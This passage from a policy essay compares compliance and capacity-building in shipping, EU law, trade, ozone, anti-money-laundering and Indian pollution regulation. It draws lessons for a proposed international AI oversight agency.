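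One explanation is Urpelainen's model, in which donors pay to prevent failures that would hurt them. Emissions and piracy harm donors wherever they occur, but a country worried about unsafe foreign ships can inspect them in its own ports. The pledges cover a single year and may have other causes, such as donors' domestic politics. Still, an IAIO that relied on donations might raise plenty of money for the risks that worry rich countries but little for routine staff wages at a poor country's regulator.

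IMO has spent more each year, but its figures for 2022 to 2024, the second set from IMO's *Technical Cooperation Committee* (2024), do not show a steady growth in training:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total spending, including long-term projects ($ million) | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Activities delivered | 181 | 206 | 181 |
| Share of planned activities delivered | 70% | 75% | 80% |
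| Advisory and assessment missions | 8 | 13 | 24 |
| People trained on courses | 2,028 | 2,590 | 1,090 |
| Fellowships | 243 | 176 | 101 |

Several governments praised IMO in 2025 for delivering a higher share of its planned activities, but the share rose because IMO had planned 50 fewer. It delivered 25 fewer activities than the year before and trained fewer than half as many people. The change may have been sensible, because advisory missions nearly doubled, and an expert who spends a week with one authority might achieve more than a course for officials from twenty. IMO may also have counted fellowships differently from year to year. These figures don't measure whether the officials did their jobs better afterwards.

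The most lasting investment is probably in education. The World Maritime University in Sweden had produced 6,087 graduates from 170 countries and territories by the end of 2023, and the IMO International Maritime Law Institute in Malta had produced 1,039 from 150. A country of two million people may need only one or two specialists in maritime law, too few to justify a school of its own, so it can send them to Malta. Some governments do not make full use of their graduates, and in July 2026 the IMO Council again urged states to recognise World Maritime University degrees in their national law.

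In 2025 IMO stopped paying for fellowships at training institutions in France, Italy and Israel to concentrate on its own two, a university and a law institute. Nigeria, Ukraine and Tanzania joined Italy in objecting that the national institutions offered short, affordable courses that IMO's own did not. The objection deserves weight because a new inspector may need three weeks of training in boarding ships more than a master's degree.

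Sharing legal expertise may be the best way for smaller states to solve the drafting problem. After a regional workshop, the Central American countries and the Dominican Republic formed a network of the legal advisers in their maritime authorities, so each adviser can now consult colleagues who are turning the same treaty into law. Other governments supported the idea, and the committee recommended it to other regions, though it also asked the members to track what the network had achieved. Guatemala promoted a related planning method, partly because the region's maritime authorities replace their managers so often that work on treaties stalls.

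### Help that produces documents

Some forms of help could improve a state's next audit without improving its enforcement. IMO's code recommends that each state have an overall maritime strategy, and auditors often note that a state lacks one. In 2025 China proposed more workshops on writing such strategies, and Oman proposed a model toolkit. A strategy can help ministries agree on who does what, but a small authority could also fill in a template and satisfy the auditor without changing how it works, which is the kind of mimicry that Andrews and colleagues describe.

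IMO's committee also counted 20 new treaty ratifications in 2024 among the "tangible results" of its regional offices. Each ratification binds a state to more rules, which may be valuable in itself. But it also adds to the work of the state's inspectors, and could worsen compliance if the state doesn't hire more staff.

IMO has begun to connect its assistance more closely to the audits. A South Korean programme launched in 2023 includes a project to help small Pacific island states inspect ships and carry out their corrective action plans. In 2025, nine years after mandatory audits began, the committee asked IMO's staff to check whether existing programmes dealt with the recurring faults and to report on the programmes' impact. Pacific governments complained that IMO delivered less of the help it had planned for their region than it did for other regions.

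### An evaluation that IMO redesigned

Independent consultants evaluated the assistance programme for 2016 to 2019 and made eight recommendations. These included combining short activities with multi-year projects, agreeing a plan with each country, expanding the network of regional offices and improving oversight of funding and delivery. In response, IMO reorganised the responsible division, revised its internal coordination and introduced a new system for handling requests. These internal changes could make IMO's help more coherent, but they do not show whether the states it helped enforced more rules.

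The next evaluation, of the programme's impact from 2020 to 2023, was due in 2024. IMO's internal oversight office judged the usual method unsuitable for such fast-changing work, and the organisation replaced the evaluation with a broader review of all its assistance from 2018 to 2029. The review was still in draft in June 2025, and IMO planned to present it to the committee a year later, with a plan for acting on its recommendations. Including the years to 2029 may be useful for planning, but the review cannot measure the effects of future courses.

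In late 2025 the IMO Assembly adopted a new capacity-development strategy. According to Marine Link, the strategy's aims include more effective implementation of IMO's rules and more sustainable funding.

### Inspecting ships whatever their flag

Port states can enforce the rules on a ship whose flag state does not. Their inspectors board foreign ships, examine their certificates and condition, and can detain a ship until its owner repairs any serious faults. Port authorities coordinate through regional agreements such as the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, for Europe and the North Atlantic, and the Tokyo Memorandum, for Asia and the Pacific. They share inspection results and rank flags by the record of their ships. Owners under a badly ranked flag can expect more inspections and delays, which makes lax registers less attractive.

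This is less blunt than the IAIO's market-access condition, because a well-kept ship from a badly run register can still trade. But it depends on the ship coming into port, and an AI service sold over the internet doesn't pass through one. The importing country could test the model before allowing companies to sell it, but it would need its own testers.

Panama, which has the world's largest ship register, appears to have improved as a flag state. It told the IMO Council in July 2026 that it had suspended some classification societies (the private companies that inspect ships for flag states), removed ships from its register and begun to check vessels more carefully before accepting them. That month it joined the Paris agreement's white list of flags with good records. Pressure from port inspectors may well have contributed, but the account of these reforms is Panama's own, and the government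 may have had other reasons for them.

The same meeting showed how port inspections can become political. Panama complained that in one month its ships had accounted for more than half of all detentions in the Tokyo agreement's region, and that most of these were in one member's ports. The United States accused China of punishing Panama for a court ruling against the port concessions of CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong company. China replied that its inspections were lawful and did not target any particular country, and that Panamanian ships had been in several fatal collisions with fishing boats. Panama answered that IMO's accident database listed only two cases, a natural death and a homicide.

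Panama's figure cannot settle the dispute, because the largest register will usually have many detentions. A fairer test would compare, for each flag, the percentage of inspected ships that Chinese ports detained before and after the ruling. Clearer rules would also make abuse easier to detect. Lloyd's Register's *Summary Report III 10* (2024) describes draft changes to IMO's inspection procedures that would put the grounds for detention in one place. But inspectors would still choose which ships to board. The IAIO faces a similar risk of abuse if customs officers in each country decide which AI products to hold at the border.

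### Inspectors whom the shipowner pays

Few flag states employ enough surveyors to examine their ships around the world. Most delegate much of the work to classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, which survey ships and issue certificates on the state's behalf. This lets a small state run a large register with a small staff, much as the IAIO's monitoring service would let a small state supervise a data centre.

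The arrangement creates a conflict of interest. The shipowner usually pays the classification society and can switch to another, so a society that insists on an expensive repair may lose a customer. Societies also have reasons to be strict, since insurers and port inspectors will notice if their ships keep failing, but a flag state that relies on those reasons alone is not really supervising the societies.

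Many states seem to do little more. The first 18 audits found 43 shortcomings in delegation. In 12 instances, the state lacked an adequate programme for overseeing the societies. Three other shortcomings occurred eight times each: failing to evaluate a society before authorising it, problems with the formal agreement, and failing to give the society proper instructions. In four more instances, the state had not supplied the society with the national laws it was supposed to apply.

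An IAIO that monitored data centres would not have quite the same conflict, as long as its income did not depend on the firms it inspected. Proposals for accredited private companies to certify AI systems come closer to the shipping model. If developers chose and paid the certifier, a state that accepted its certificates would need at least one person able to question them and the power to stop accepting them, as Panama did with some classification societies.

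### Whether weak flags have improved

The mandatory scheme has audited each state only once, so IMO cannot yet show how states' results changed between two full audits. The second cycle will allow that comparison, though the lighter audits will cover fewer subjects. For now, the 1978 tanker rules are better evidence that enforcement can change what shipowners do, but we can learn little from them about whether training a weak flag state's officials has the same effect.

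IMO's slow schedule could help researchers measure the effect of audits. Because the first cycle took ten years, they could compare detention rates for ships from flag states audited early with rates for ships from states still waiting. They could then check whether audited states that received an expert or a long-term project improved more than those that received only a report, but IMO would have to release more of its data on what each state received.

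Such a study would have to follow individual ships as well as flags. Suppose a register has 100 ships, 20 of them in poor condition, and its government hires better inspectors. If the owners of those 20 move them to another register, the first flag's record improves, but the dangerous ships are still at sea. An AI regulator that drove its most careless developers into a neighbouring country would appear to succeed in the same way.

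## Comparisons across treaties: money, deadlines and penalties

Researchers cannot use the aviation and shipping records to separate the effect of help from that of audits and lost business, because most weak states faced all three at once. They can do somewhat better by comparing many states under the same rules, or many treaties with different rules. But donors choose which governments to aid, and they pick weak ones, which break more rules, and favoured ones, which might have improved anyway.

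Suppose that weak states receive help and comply 50% of the time, but would have complied only 30% of the time without it. Strong states receive no help and comply 80% of the time. A simple comparison of the two groups makes help appear to lower compliance by 30 percentage points, although it raised the weak states' compliance by 20 points.

### How the European Union combines help with pressure

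EU law offers one of the largest comparisons, since a single body pursues breaches by all the member states and publishes the numbers. Tallberg (2002) used these numbers in *Paths to Compliance* to argue that help and penalties work best together. He describes the EU's system as a ladder that starts with money for adjustment, extra time for new members, exchanges of officials and guidance on unclear rules, then moves up to monitoring and legal proceedings, and ends with fines.

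The European Commission, the EU's executive, first talks informally with a government it suspects of breaking EU law, which clears up many misunderstandings. If the talks fail, it sends a formal notice, then a "reasoned opinion" setting out the legal case, and then takes the state to the European Court of Justice. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to the 12 longest-standing members. Only 38% of these led to a reasoned opinion and 11% to a court referral.

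The falling numbers do not prove that pressure works, because the easiest cases drop out first and some governments were probably about to pass the overdue law anyway. A change to the rules in 1993 is better evidence. Until then, a government that ignored a judgment risked only another judgment, and the backlog of ignored judgments kept growing. The new rules let the Court impose daily fines, and governments began to clear the backlog. France settled one case 11 years after losing it, a delay surely not caused by a lack of competent lawyers. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed fines in 21 cases, of between €6,000 and €264,000 a day, and the Court had to impose only one, on Greece over a waste dump in Crete. However, the Commission also tightened its procedures in the 1990s, so the fines may not fully explain the improvement.

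Tallberg has less evidence about the effect of help. The EU offered its members both help and pressure, so no group faced penalties alone. His clearest case of inability is Finland, where the semi-autonomous Åland Islands had their own legislative powers and held up the adoption of EU directives (laws that each member must write into its national law). Training would not have removed this constitutional obstacle, but new proceedings against Finland fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999 after the government reached an arrangement with the islands.

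Staff shortages explain only part of the pattern. Research teams that studied 17 directives in the 1980s found gaps in the number or quality of officials in Belgium, Britain, Greece, Ireland and Italy, but rarely in France. Yet Britain and Ireland had better compliance records than France. Tallberg concludes that administrative weakness is a supplementary cause of breaches.

That conclusion depends partly on how Tallberg defines inability. He counts a government as unable only if it lacks the authority to impose a rule, so one that gives way to lobbyists counts as unwilling. Spain refused to carry out air pollution directives modelled on German law because upgrading its own system would have been expensive. Tallberg treats this as a choice. A much poorer country facing the same bill could reasonably say it was unable to comply, and the dispute would then be about how much a government can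 fairly be expected to spend.

Tallberg also cites a collection of studies on eight areas of environmental regulation, edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff. The studies found that enforcement tools worked when governments used them, especially when the penalty was to withdraw assistance. Assistance can therefore put pressure on a state as well as make it more capable. If an IAIO recalled its engineers, though, the chips would keep running with less supervision, which is also the drawback of trade exclusion.

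### Powerful states and inefficient ones

Börzel (2021), in *Why Noncompliance*, tested the two explanations statistically. She counted the reasoned opinions sent each year from 1979 to 2012 to the 15 states that had joined the EU by 1995, which gave her 440 observations. She compared these counts with each state's votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, the quality of its bureaucracy, its income, public opinion and other factors.

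States tended to break more rules if they had more votes and fewer if they had better bureaucracies. Income per head made no significant difference once the model included the other factors. Italy and France are among the EU's richer members but comply about as badly as Greece and Portugal. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study of more than 6,300 violations, found a similar pattern. Britain and Italy had similar political power, but Britain had a far more efficient bureaucracy and complied much better. This is fairly good news for poor countries, because an efficient bureaucracy may matter more than national wealth.

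Börzel's model also shows how correlations between aid and compliance can mislead. States that received more money from the EU than they paid in did not comply significantly better or worse than the others. When she extended the data to 2017, net recipients had significantly more breaches. She suggests that receiving money may be a sign of low capacity. Much of the money also went to regional development and other economic adjustment, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training inspectors.

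The time a state takes to repair a breach may be better evidence of its motives than the breach itself. In *Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments*, Börzel, Hofmann and Panke (2009) followed 5,285 cases against 12 members from the reasoned opinion onwards. Of these, 1,646 went to the Court, which ruled on 808, and 115 went back because the state had not obeyed. Portugal had a poor record at first but settled its cases in 1.1 years on average, faster than any other member. Germany, with an efficient bureaucracy and many votes, took 2 years, almost as long as Italy. Börzel, Hofmann and Panke conclude that capacity helps states avoid and end breaches they did not intend, while power lets them hold out through the proceedings.

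An IAIO could use the same clue. A state that starts repairs as soon as it hears of a fault is a good candidate for help, while one that has the staff and still delays for years probably needs a penalty. Some faults take longer to fix than others, so a fair comparison would have to be between similar cases.

Good compliance records can also come from easy rules. Börzel found fewer breaches in countries where more of the public opposed EU membership. She argues that their governments could credibly say voters would not accept a burdensome law, and so bargained for a less burdensome one. Britain got negotiators, over more than 40 meetings, to shorten the list of projects that would need an environmental impact assessment. Germany won no such concessions and took 14 years to bring its law into line. Britain's better record may therefore partly reflect its skill in negotiating easier rules, which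 is the problem of undemanding agreements that Downs and colleagues described.

All these studies are limited because, as Börzel (2001) acknowledged, no data measure how often EU members actually break the rules. The Commission spots missing laws far more easily than missing inspections, so a government that passes the required laws but lacks the capacity to enforce them may look compliant in the figures.

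### Eastern Europe before and after joining

The closest European parallel to the IAIO's plan is EU enlargement. Before ten central and eastern European countries joined in 2004 and 2007, they had to write a large body of EU law into their own and set up procedures for applying it. The EU gave them substantial money and technical help and made membership conditional on the results.

In their first ten years as members, these countries received fewer reasoned opinions than most of the older ones, even though their bureaucracies generally scored badly. Börzel attributes this to small central units, which another researcher called "islands of excellence", that tracked and coordinated EU legislation. If she is right, the invented country could build a competent AI office without reforming its whole civil service.

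These countries' good record lasted after they joined the EU, which is encouraging because the EU's leverage was greatest before accession. Their record was strongest in passing laws on time. In applying those laws, they lost their lead over the older members but did not fall behind, except perhaps in social policy. Governments passed laws quickly partly by bypassing their parliaments. An AI regulator might later regret that approach if it needed political support for an unpopular inspection.

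Eastern European countries were given help, a very large reward and a deadline at the same time, and most of their public wanted to join the EU, so we cannot tell from these ten countries what the help would have achieved by itself. The help also did not bind later governments. Poland, which has far more votes than the other newcomers, moved closer to the worst compliers over time. The EU eventually opened sanctions procedures against both Poland and Hungary for breaching its fundamental values, in disputes that had little to do with a shortage of trained officials.

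### Pooling studies of many treaties

Steven Hoffman and colleagues at the Global Strategy Lab, a Canadian research group, spent ten years gathering studies of whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to pool the results, according to an interview in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work*.

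The pooled results, published in 2022, showed that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights and other subjects mostly did not. Among the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to make those other treaties more effective. Global Strategy Lab's *Most existing international treaties do not work* reports that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. It advises that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

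The evidence is too weak to justify stating that advice so firmly. Governments decide which treaties get penalties, and they may add them mainly to agreements they already intend to keep or whose breaches are easy to detect. In either case, treaties with penalties would succeed more often even if the penalties had no effect. The study also compared ways of holding governments to account, so it gives little guidance about money or training.

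Trade may be special because governments exchange concessions and can withdraw them. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with human rights, where one state gains little directly from another's compliance, and with disarmament, where every state wants all the others to comply and so values independent inspection. AI rules would resemble both trade and disarmament, because access to chips is a concession that governments can withdraw, and an unlicensed model would also endanger states other than the one that allowed it.

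### Customs reform: duties that wait for help

The World Trade Organization's agreement on trade facilitation, in force since February 2017, obliges members to simplify their customs procedures. It is unusual in letting poorer members decide which duties will depend on help. As *The Trade Facilitation Agreement* defines them, each provision goes into one of three categories:

- Category A: the member applies it as soon as the agreement takes effect, or within a year if it is one of the least-developed countries.
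- Category B: the member applies it after a transitional period.
- Category C: the member applies it after a transitional period and once it has acquired the capacity through outside assistance.

In an AI agreement on this model, the invented country might put its register of chip owners in Category A, data centre inspections in B and model testing in C. Donors would then know what the country needed, and its government could not use its lack of testers as an excuse for having no register.

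Under the agreement, a member that needs more time can ask for an extension. If it cannot get one and still judges that it lacks the capacity for a Category C duty, it notifies the WTO's Committee on Trade Facilitation. Under Article 18, the committee must set up a group of five independent experts within 60 days, and the group then has 120 days to make a recommendation. Meanwhile, other members cannot bring a legal dispute over that duty. For most developing countries, this protection ends when the committee meets to consider the recommendation. For the least-developed countries, it ends when the committee makes a decision or 24 months after that meeting, whichever is earlier.

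The member therefore decides for itself when it is ready, but if it keeps pleading incapacity, outside experts examine the claim and it eventually risks a lawsuit. That risk may be small in practice, because another government would have to think it worthwhile to sue a poor country over slow customs clearance. Tallberg notes that EU members almost never take one another to court, even when they can.

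According to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026), published on 4 December, members have notified implementation of 89.6% of their commitments, up from 71.6% at the end of 2021. The rate for the least-developed countries rose from 34.2% to 72.3%. Members also reported practical gains, including a border crossing that now takes 30 minutes instead of 72 hours.

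These percentages come from the WTO's database, which uses only members' own notifications (WTO, 2026), and part of the rise may only reflect scheduled implementation dates arriving. Nobody audits customs posts the way ICAO audits aviation authorities. The remaining work is probably harder than average, since members still struggle with single windows (one place where a trader can submit every document) and with cooperation between border agencies. About a third of all Category C measures are due between 2026 and 2030, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Advance Review of Trade Facilitation Agreement Implementation*.

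The figures also do not show that aid produced the progress. UNCTAD (2026), the UN's trade and development body, says that support for these reforms has declined over the past five years, the same period in which the poorest countries' rate more than doubled. Earlier aid may have taken time to work, or governments may have acted because importers and exporters wanted faster borders. Thirteen developing countries completed 41 Category C measures with their own money. Some may have found unexpected funds, and others may have asked for help they did not strictly need, which is tempting when each state writes its own list.

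Donors pay for the help, but the agreement does not fix how much they must give. A dedicated facility offers grants to members that no other partner will assist, but in 2025 it received only six applications for project preparation grants (Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility, 2026). The need seems much greater. Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of trade facilitation agreement* reports that by February 2026 members had submitted 364 requests for more time, three-quarters of them for Category C measures. In October several groups of developing countries told the committee they were worried about the facility's future, according to the WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026).

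Delay is tolerable in customs, where it mainly slows trade. But if a state postponed testing frontier models until 2030, its data centres would keep running in the meantime. An IAIO could require states that defer such duties to accept its monitoring service until they are ready. This would protect other countries and give governments that dislike having foreign inspectors a reason to finish their own preparations.

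### The ozone fund: paying the extra cost

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries time and guaranteed money. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. Rich countries had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known group of these chemicals, by 1996, apart from a few essential uses, while developing countries had until 2010.

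Since 1991 the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has paid the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, meaning the expenses a country would not otherwise have had. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, but would have spent $400,000 replacing worn-out machines anyway. Its incremental cost is $600,000. Rich members contribute to the Fund based on the scale that sets their UN dues. The agreed budget was up to $240 million for the first three years and $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

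The donor governments had a strong interest of their own in offering this money, as Urpelainen's model would predict. China and India refused to join the treaty until the Fund existed, and their growing industries could have cancelled out much of what everyone else achieved.

Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the Fund's executive committee, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of each group. The Fund usually pays for a national plan in instalments and checks the reported cuts before releasing more money. Under the protocol, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps can declare that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived. The members, not the country itself, decide what to do at their next meeting, and no one can start non-compliance proceedings against the country before then.

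Developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs by the 2010 deadline. The Fund very probably helped, since it paid for the conversion of thousands of factories and for national ozone offices that collected data and ran import licences. But manufacturers were also developing substitutes, and the protocol banned trade in the chemicals with countries outside it. No similar group of countries went without the Fund, so the size of its effect is uncertain. Russia, which did not count as a developing country, also received help, but Tallberg reports that its persistent breach ended only when institutions associated with the protocol threatened penalties.

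An AI fund may not do as well, for three reasons. A converted factory rarely has a reason to go back to the old chemical, whereas a regulator needs salaries every year. Accountants can estimate the cost of a new production line more easily than the cost of a competent inspectorate. A factory owner could usually buy a substitute for CFCs, but a firm that wants to train a model without a licence has no such substitute.

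Cheating on the ozone rules is also unusually easy to detect, because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace an unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2012. Eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase, although China had received money from the Fund to end production. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists in a neighbouring country could not detect an unlicensed AI training run by sampling the air.

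### Money laundering: publishing a list of deficient states

The Financial Action Task Force relies mostly on pressure. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses in their controls by set dates, and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous. It tells governments to require stricter checks on transactions with black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to take further countermeasures. Much of the pressure comes from banks, which may decide that serving customers in a listed country is no longer worth the effort.

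Estimates of the damage from grey-listing vary with what researchers measure. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund paper on developing and emerging economies, used machine learning to adjust for other influences on investment and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment instructions. It found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change, and there was little sign of an effect on trade.

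Neither study could assign countries to the list at random. A government may be listed during a conflict or corruption scandal that would have frightened investors anyway, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this. The two results still make it likely that listing harms countries, though by an uncertain amount. A list of badly regulated states published by an IAIO might have less effect, because chip suppliers and AI customers would not face the same legal risks as banks unless governments imposed them.

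The pressure does seem to change laws. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted ones. It is less clear whether enforcement follows. According to the Task Force's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. Yet the Task Force rated 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed for results as low or moderate at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering. The gap resembles the one in ICAO's audits. Mimicry could explain it, but so could a standard that is very hard to meet.

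*Global Shell Games* (2014) reports a more direct test of practice. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. International standards required the firms to ask for proof of identity, but many did not. Firms in well-known tax havens were much more careful than those in rich countries such as the United States. The havens had been under international pressure for years, so their reforms may well have changed practice as well as law. They also had a valuable industry to protect, which most poor countries on the grey list do not.

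A listed state pays for its own reforms. The IMF, the World Bank and donor governments offer technical help, but the Task Force has no fund like the one for ozone. Once a government has substantially completed its action plan, assessors visit to confirm that the reforms have begun and have political backing. The Task Force's members then decide whether to remove the state from the list. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 tasks under two successive plans. A state that keeps pleading incapacity stays on the grey list and may be moved to the black list. The Task Force moved Myanmar there in October 2022, after the deadlines in its plan had expired with most of the work undone.

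Critics long complained that this system put the greatest burden on countries with the least money and expertise. In 2024 the Task Force changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors. It now puts the UN's least-developed countries under this review only if they pose a significant risk, and gives them two years instead of one to make progress before it considers listing them.

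That is a sensible exception for an IAIO to copy, provided it measures risk by the computing power a country hosts and not by its wealth. The invented country would get no extra time under that test.

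## Field experiments: what happens when regulators get more inspectors, better auditors or better instruments

Assigning foreign aid by lottery would remove the bias that arises when donors choose whom to help, but few governments would allow it. A regulator, however, can hold a lottery among the firms and inspectors it supervises. If chance alone decides which factories get extra inspections, those that get them and those that don't should otherwise be alike on average, so a large gap between them afterwards is probably an effect of the inspections.

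A group of economists ran several such experiments with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants in western India. Pollution limits there are strict, and many plants exceed them. The economists helped design the reforms and raised money for part of the work, so the board received something close to capacity-building, though no treaty obliged it to improve.

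### Twice as many inspections

In one experiment the board roughly doubled how often it inspected a randomly chosen group of plants. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, each plant in the group was guaranteed one visit in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. An engineer and a scientist made each visit. The board could not choose where to send these extra teams.

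Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that compliance rose only slightly. They explain why in *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary for Microeconomic Insights. The extra visits caught many more plants polluting at one or two times the legal limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit. The board reserved its harshest penalties for those extreme polluters, which its inspectors already visited often. An ordinary plant could have expected to escape a penalty even if inspectors had come every day. The main response came from plants just above the limit, which moved to just below it.

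The board normally inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but it could inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the board chose for itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result. It also implies that the experiment, which assigned extra inspections at random, was a harsh test of hiring more inspectors, since an agency would normally let new staff follow up their suspicions.

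An IAIO might prefer random inspections because they stop officials from sparing well-connected firms. The Gujarat results suggest that this protection sacrifices much of the benefit of letting inspectors choose their targets. A sensible compromise is to let inspectors choose most of their targets and select the rest at random, which would also show what the inspectors were missing. In Gujarat, the board's information was still poor, because a few half-hour checks cannot show how much a plant pollutes in a year.

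### Auditors whom the factory no longer chooses

Since 1996 Gujarat has also required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as shipowners pay classification societies. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

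The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and a lottery put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
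- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%.

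Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules. These firms already knew how to measure pollution, so training would probably have changed little. Higher pay alone might not have helped either. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was fairly high.

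An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off electricity in under 10% of cases when it found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when the plant was above ten times the limit.

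The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. An assessor who counted only compliant readings would have missed most of the improvement. An IAIO should therefore also record how serious each violation is.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the influence of extreme readings is limited. The result is also hard to reconcile fully with the inspection experiment. If the board already knew which plants were dirtiest, honest audits should have added little to what it knew. Perhaps the audits worked because regular, credible reports made penalties harder to avoid.

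The plants under the new rules faced all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. But the pollution levels auditors reported jumped when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The board later issued new guidelines based on the findings, according to the International Growth Centre's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*.

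### Monitors that could not support a fine

Better monitoring instruments alone had no effect on emissions in Gujarat, according to *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025). Before the last of the Gujarat experiments, the researchers tested devices that continuously measure the particles leaving a chimney and send the readings to the board. A lottery decided when each plant installed them.

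Much of this was due to the law, which allowed only samples that an official had taken in person to support a penalty. The board could therefore use the new readings to decide where to send inspectors but not to punish anyone. India had required such monitors at large plants in 17 industries since 2014, yet regulators made little use of the data in enforcement.

The main experiment gave the readings legal force. The board required 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat to install monitors, then assigned 162 at random to an emissions market. The other 156 stayed under the old limits. Each plant in the market needed a permit for every kilogram of particles it emitted. The board gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade them. After each period of four to six weeks, a plant with too few permits was fined twice the maximum permit price for every kilogram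 it had not covered. The board took the fine from a deposit the plant had already paid.

The board enforced the rule from the first period, when two plants held too few permits. One of them had not paid its deposit, so the board closed it for two weeks. It eventually paid 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost. Over the whole experiment, plants held enough permits 99% of the time.

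Before the market opened, only 66% of the same plants had met the old limits. The two figures measure different things, because a dirty plant can comply with the market's rule by buying permits. The fall in emissions is better evidence. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the comparison plants over about a year of trading, interrupted by a pandemic lockdown. Greenstone and colleagues also estimate that trading made any given reduction 11% cheaper, since plants that could cut emissions cheaply made more of the cuts.

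Both groups had monitors, so the equipment cannot explain the difference between them. But the market combined trading with automatic fines and a cap on total emissions, which the board lowered from 280 to 170 tonnes a month once it had better data. Workshops also taught officials and plant managers how the system worked. The experiment cannot separate these influences, and fines without trading might have achieved much of the reduction.

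Some monitors also stopped sending data, and factories blamed their internet connections. The board began to treat every missing reading as a high one, and everyone's monitors suddenly started working, according to Michael Greenstone, quoted in Think Global Health.

An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule. If chips could report their own activity, the law might presume that a data centre with missing reports had hosted an unlicensed training run unless the operator proved otherwise. Without such a law, the two officials in the invented country could receive data constantly and still be unable to act on it. The system would also take time to build. The Surat market opened in 2019, nine years after the researchers proposed emissions markets to Indian regulators and six years after a panel drafted technical standards for the monitors.

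### Why extra staff may achieve so little

The Gujarat results suggest that more resources change what firms do when they reach the worst offenders, when reports are honest and when a finding has consequences. These conditions multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency makes 100 inspections a year, that 10% of them reach a serious offender, that inspectors report half of those offenders honestly and that 40% of the honest reports lead to a penalty:

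100 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 2 penalties a year

Doubling the number of inspections would produce four penalties, and so would complete honesty with no new inspectors. If the courts rejected the evidence, the last figure would be zero, and more inspectors or monitors could not raise the total. A donor should find out which figure is lowest before it pays for anything. In the invented country, the first figure is lowest because the officials cannot enter the data centre.

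### What may not carry over to AI

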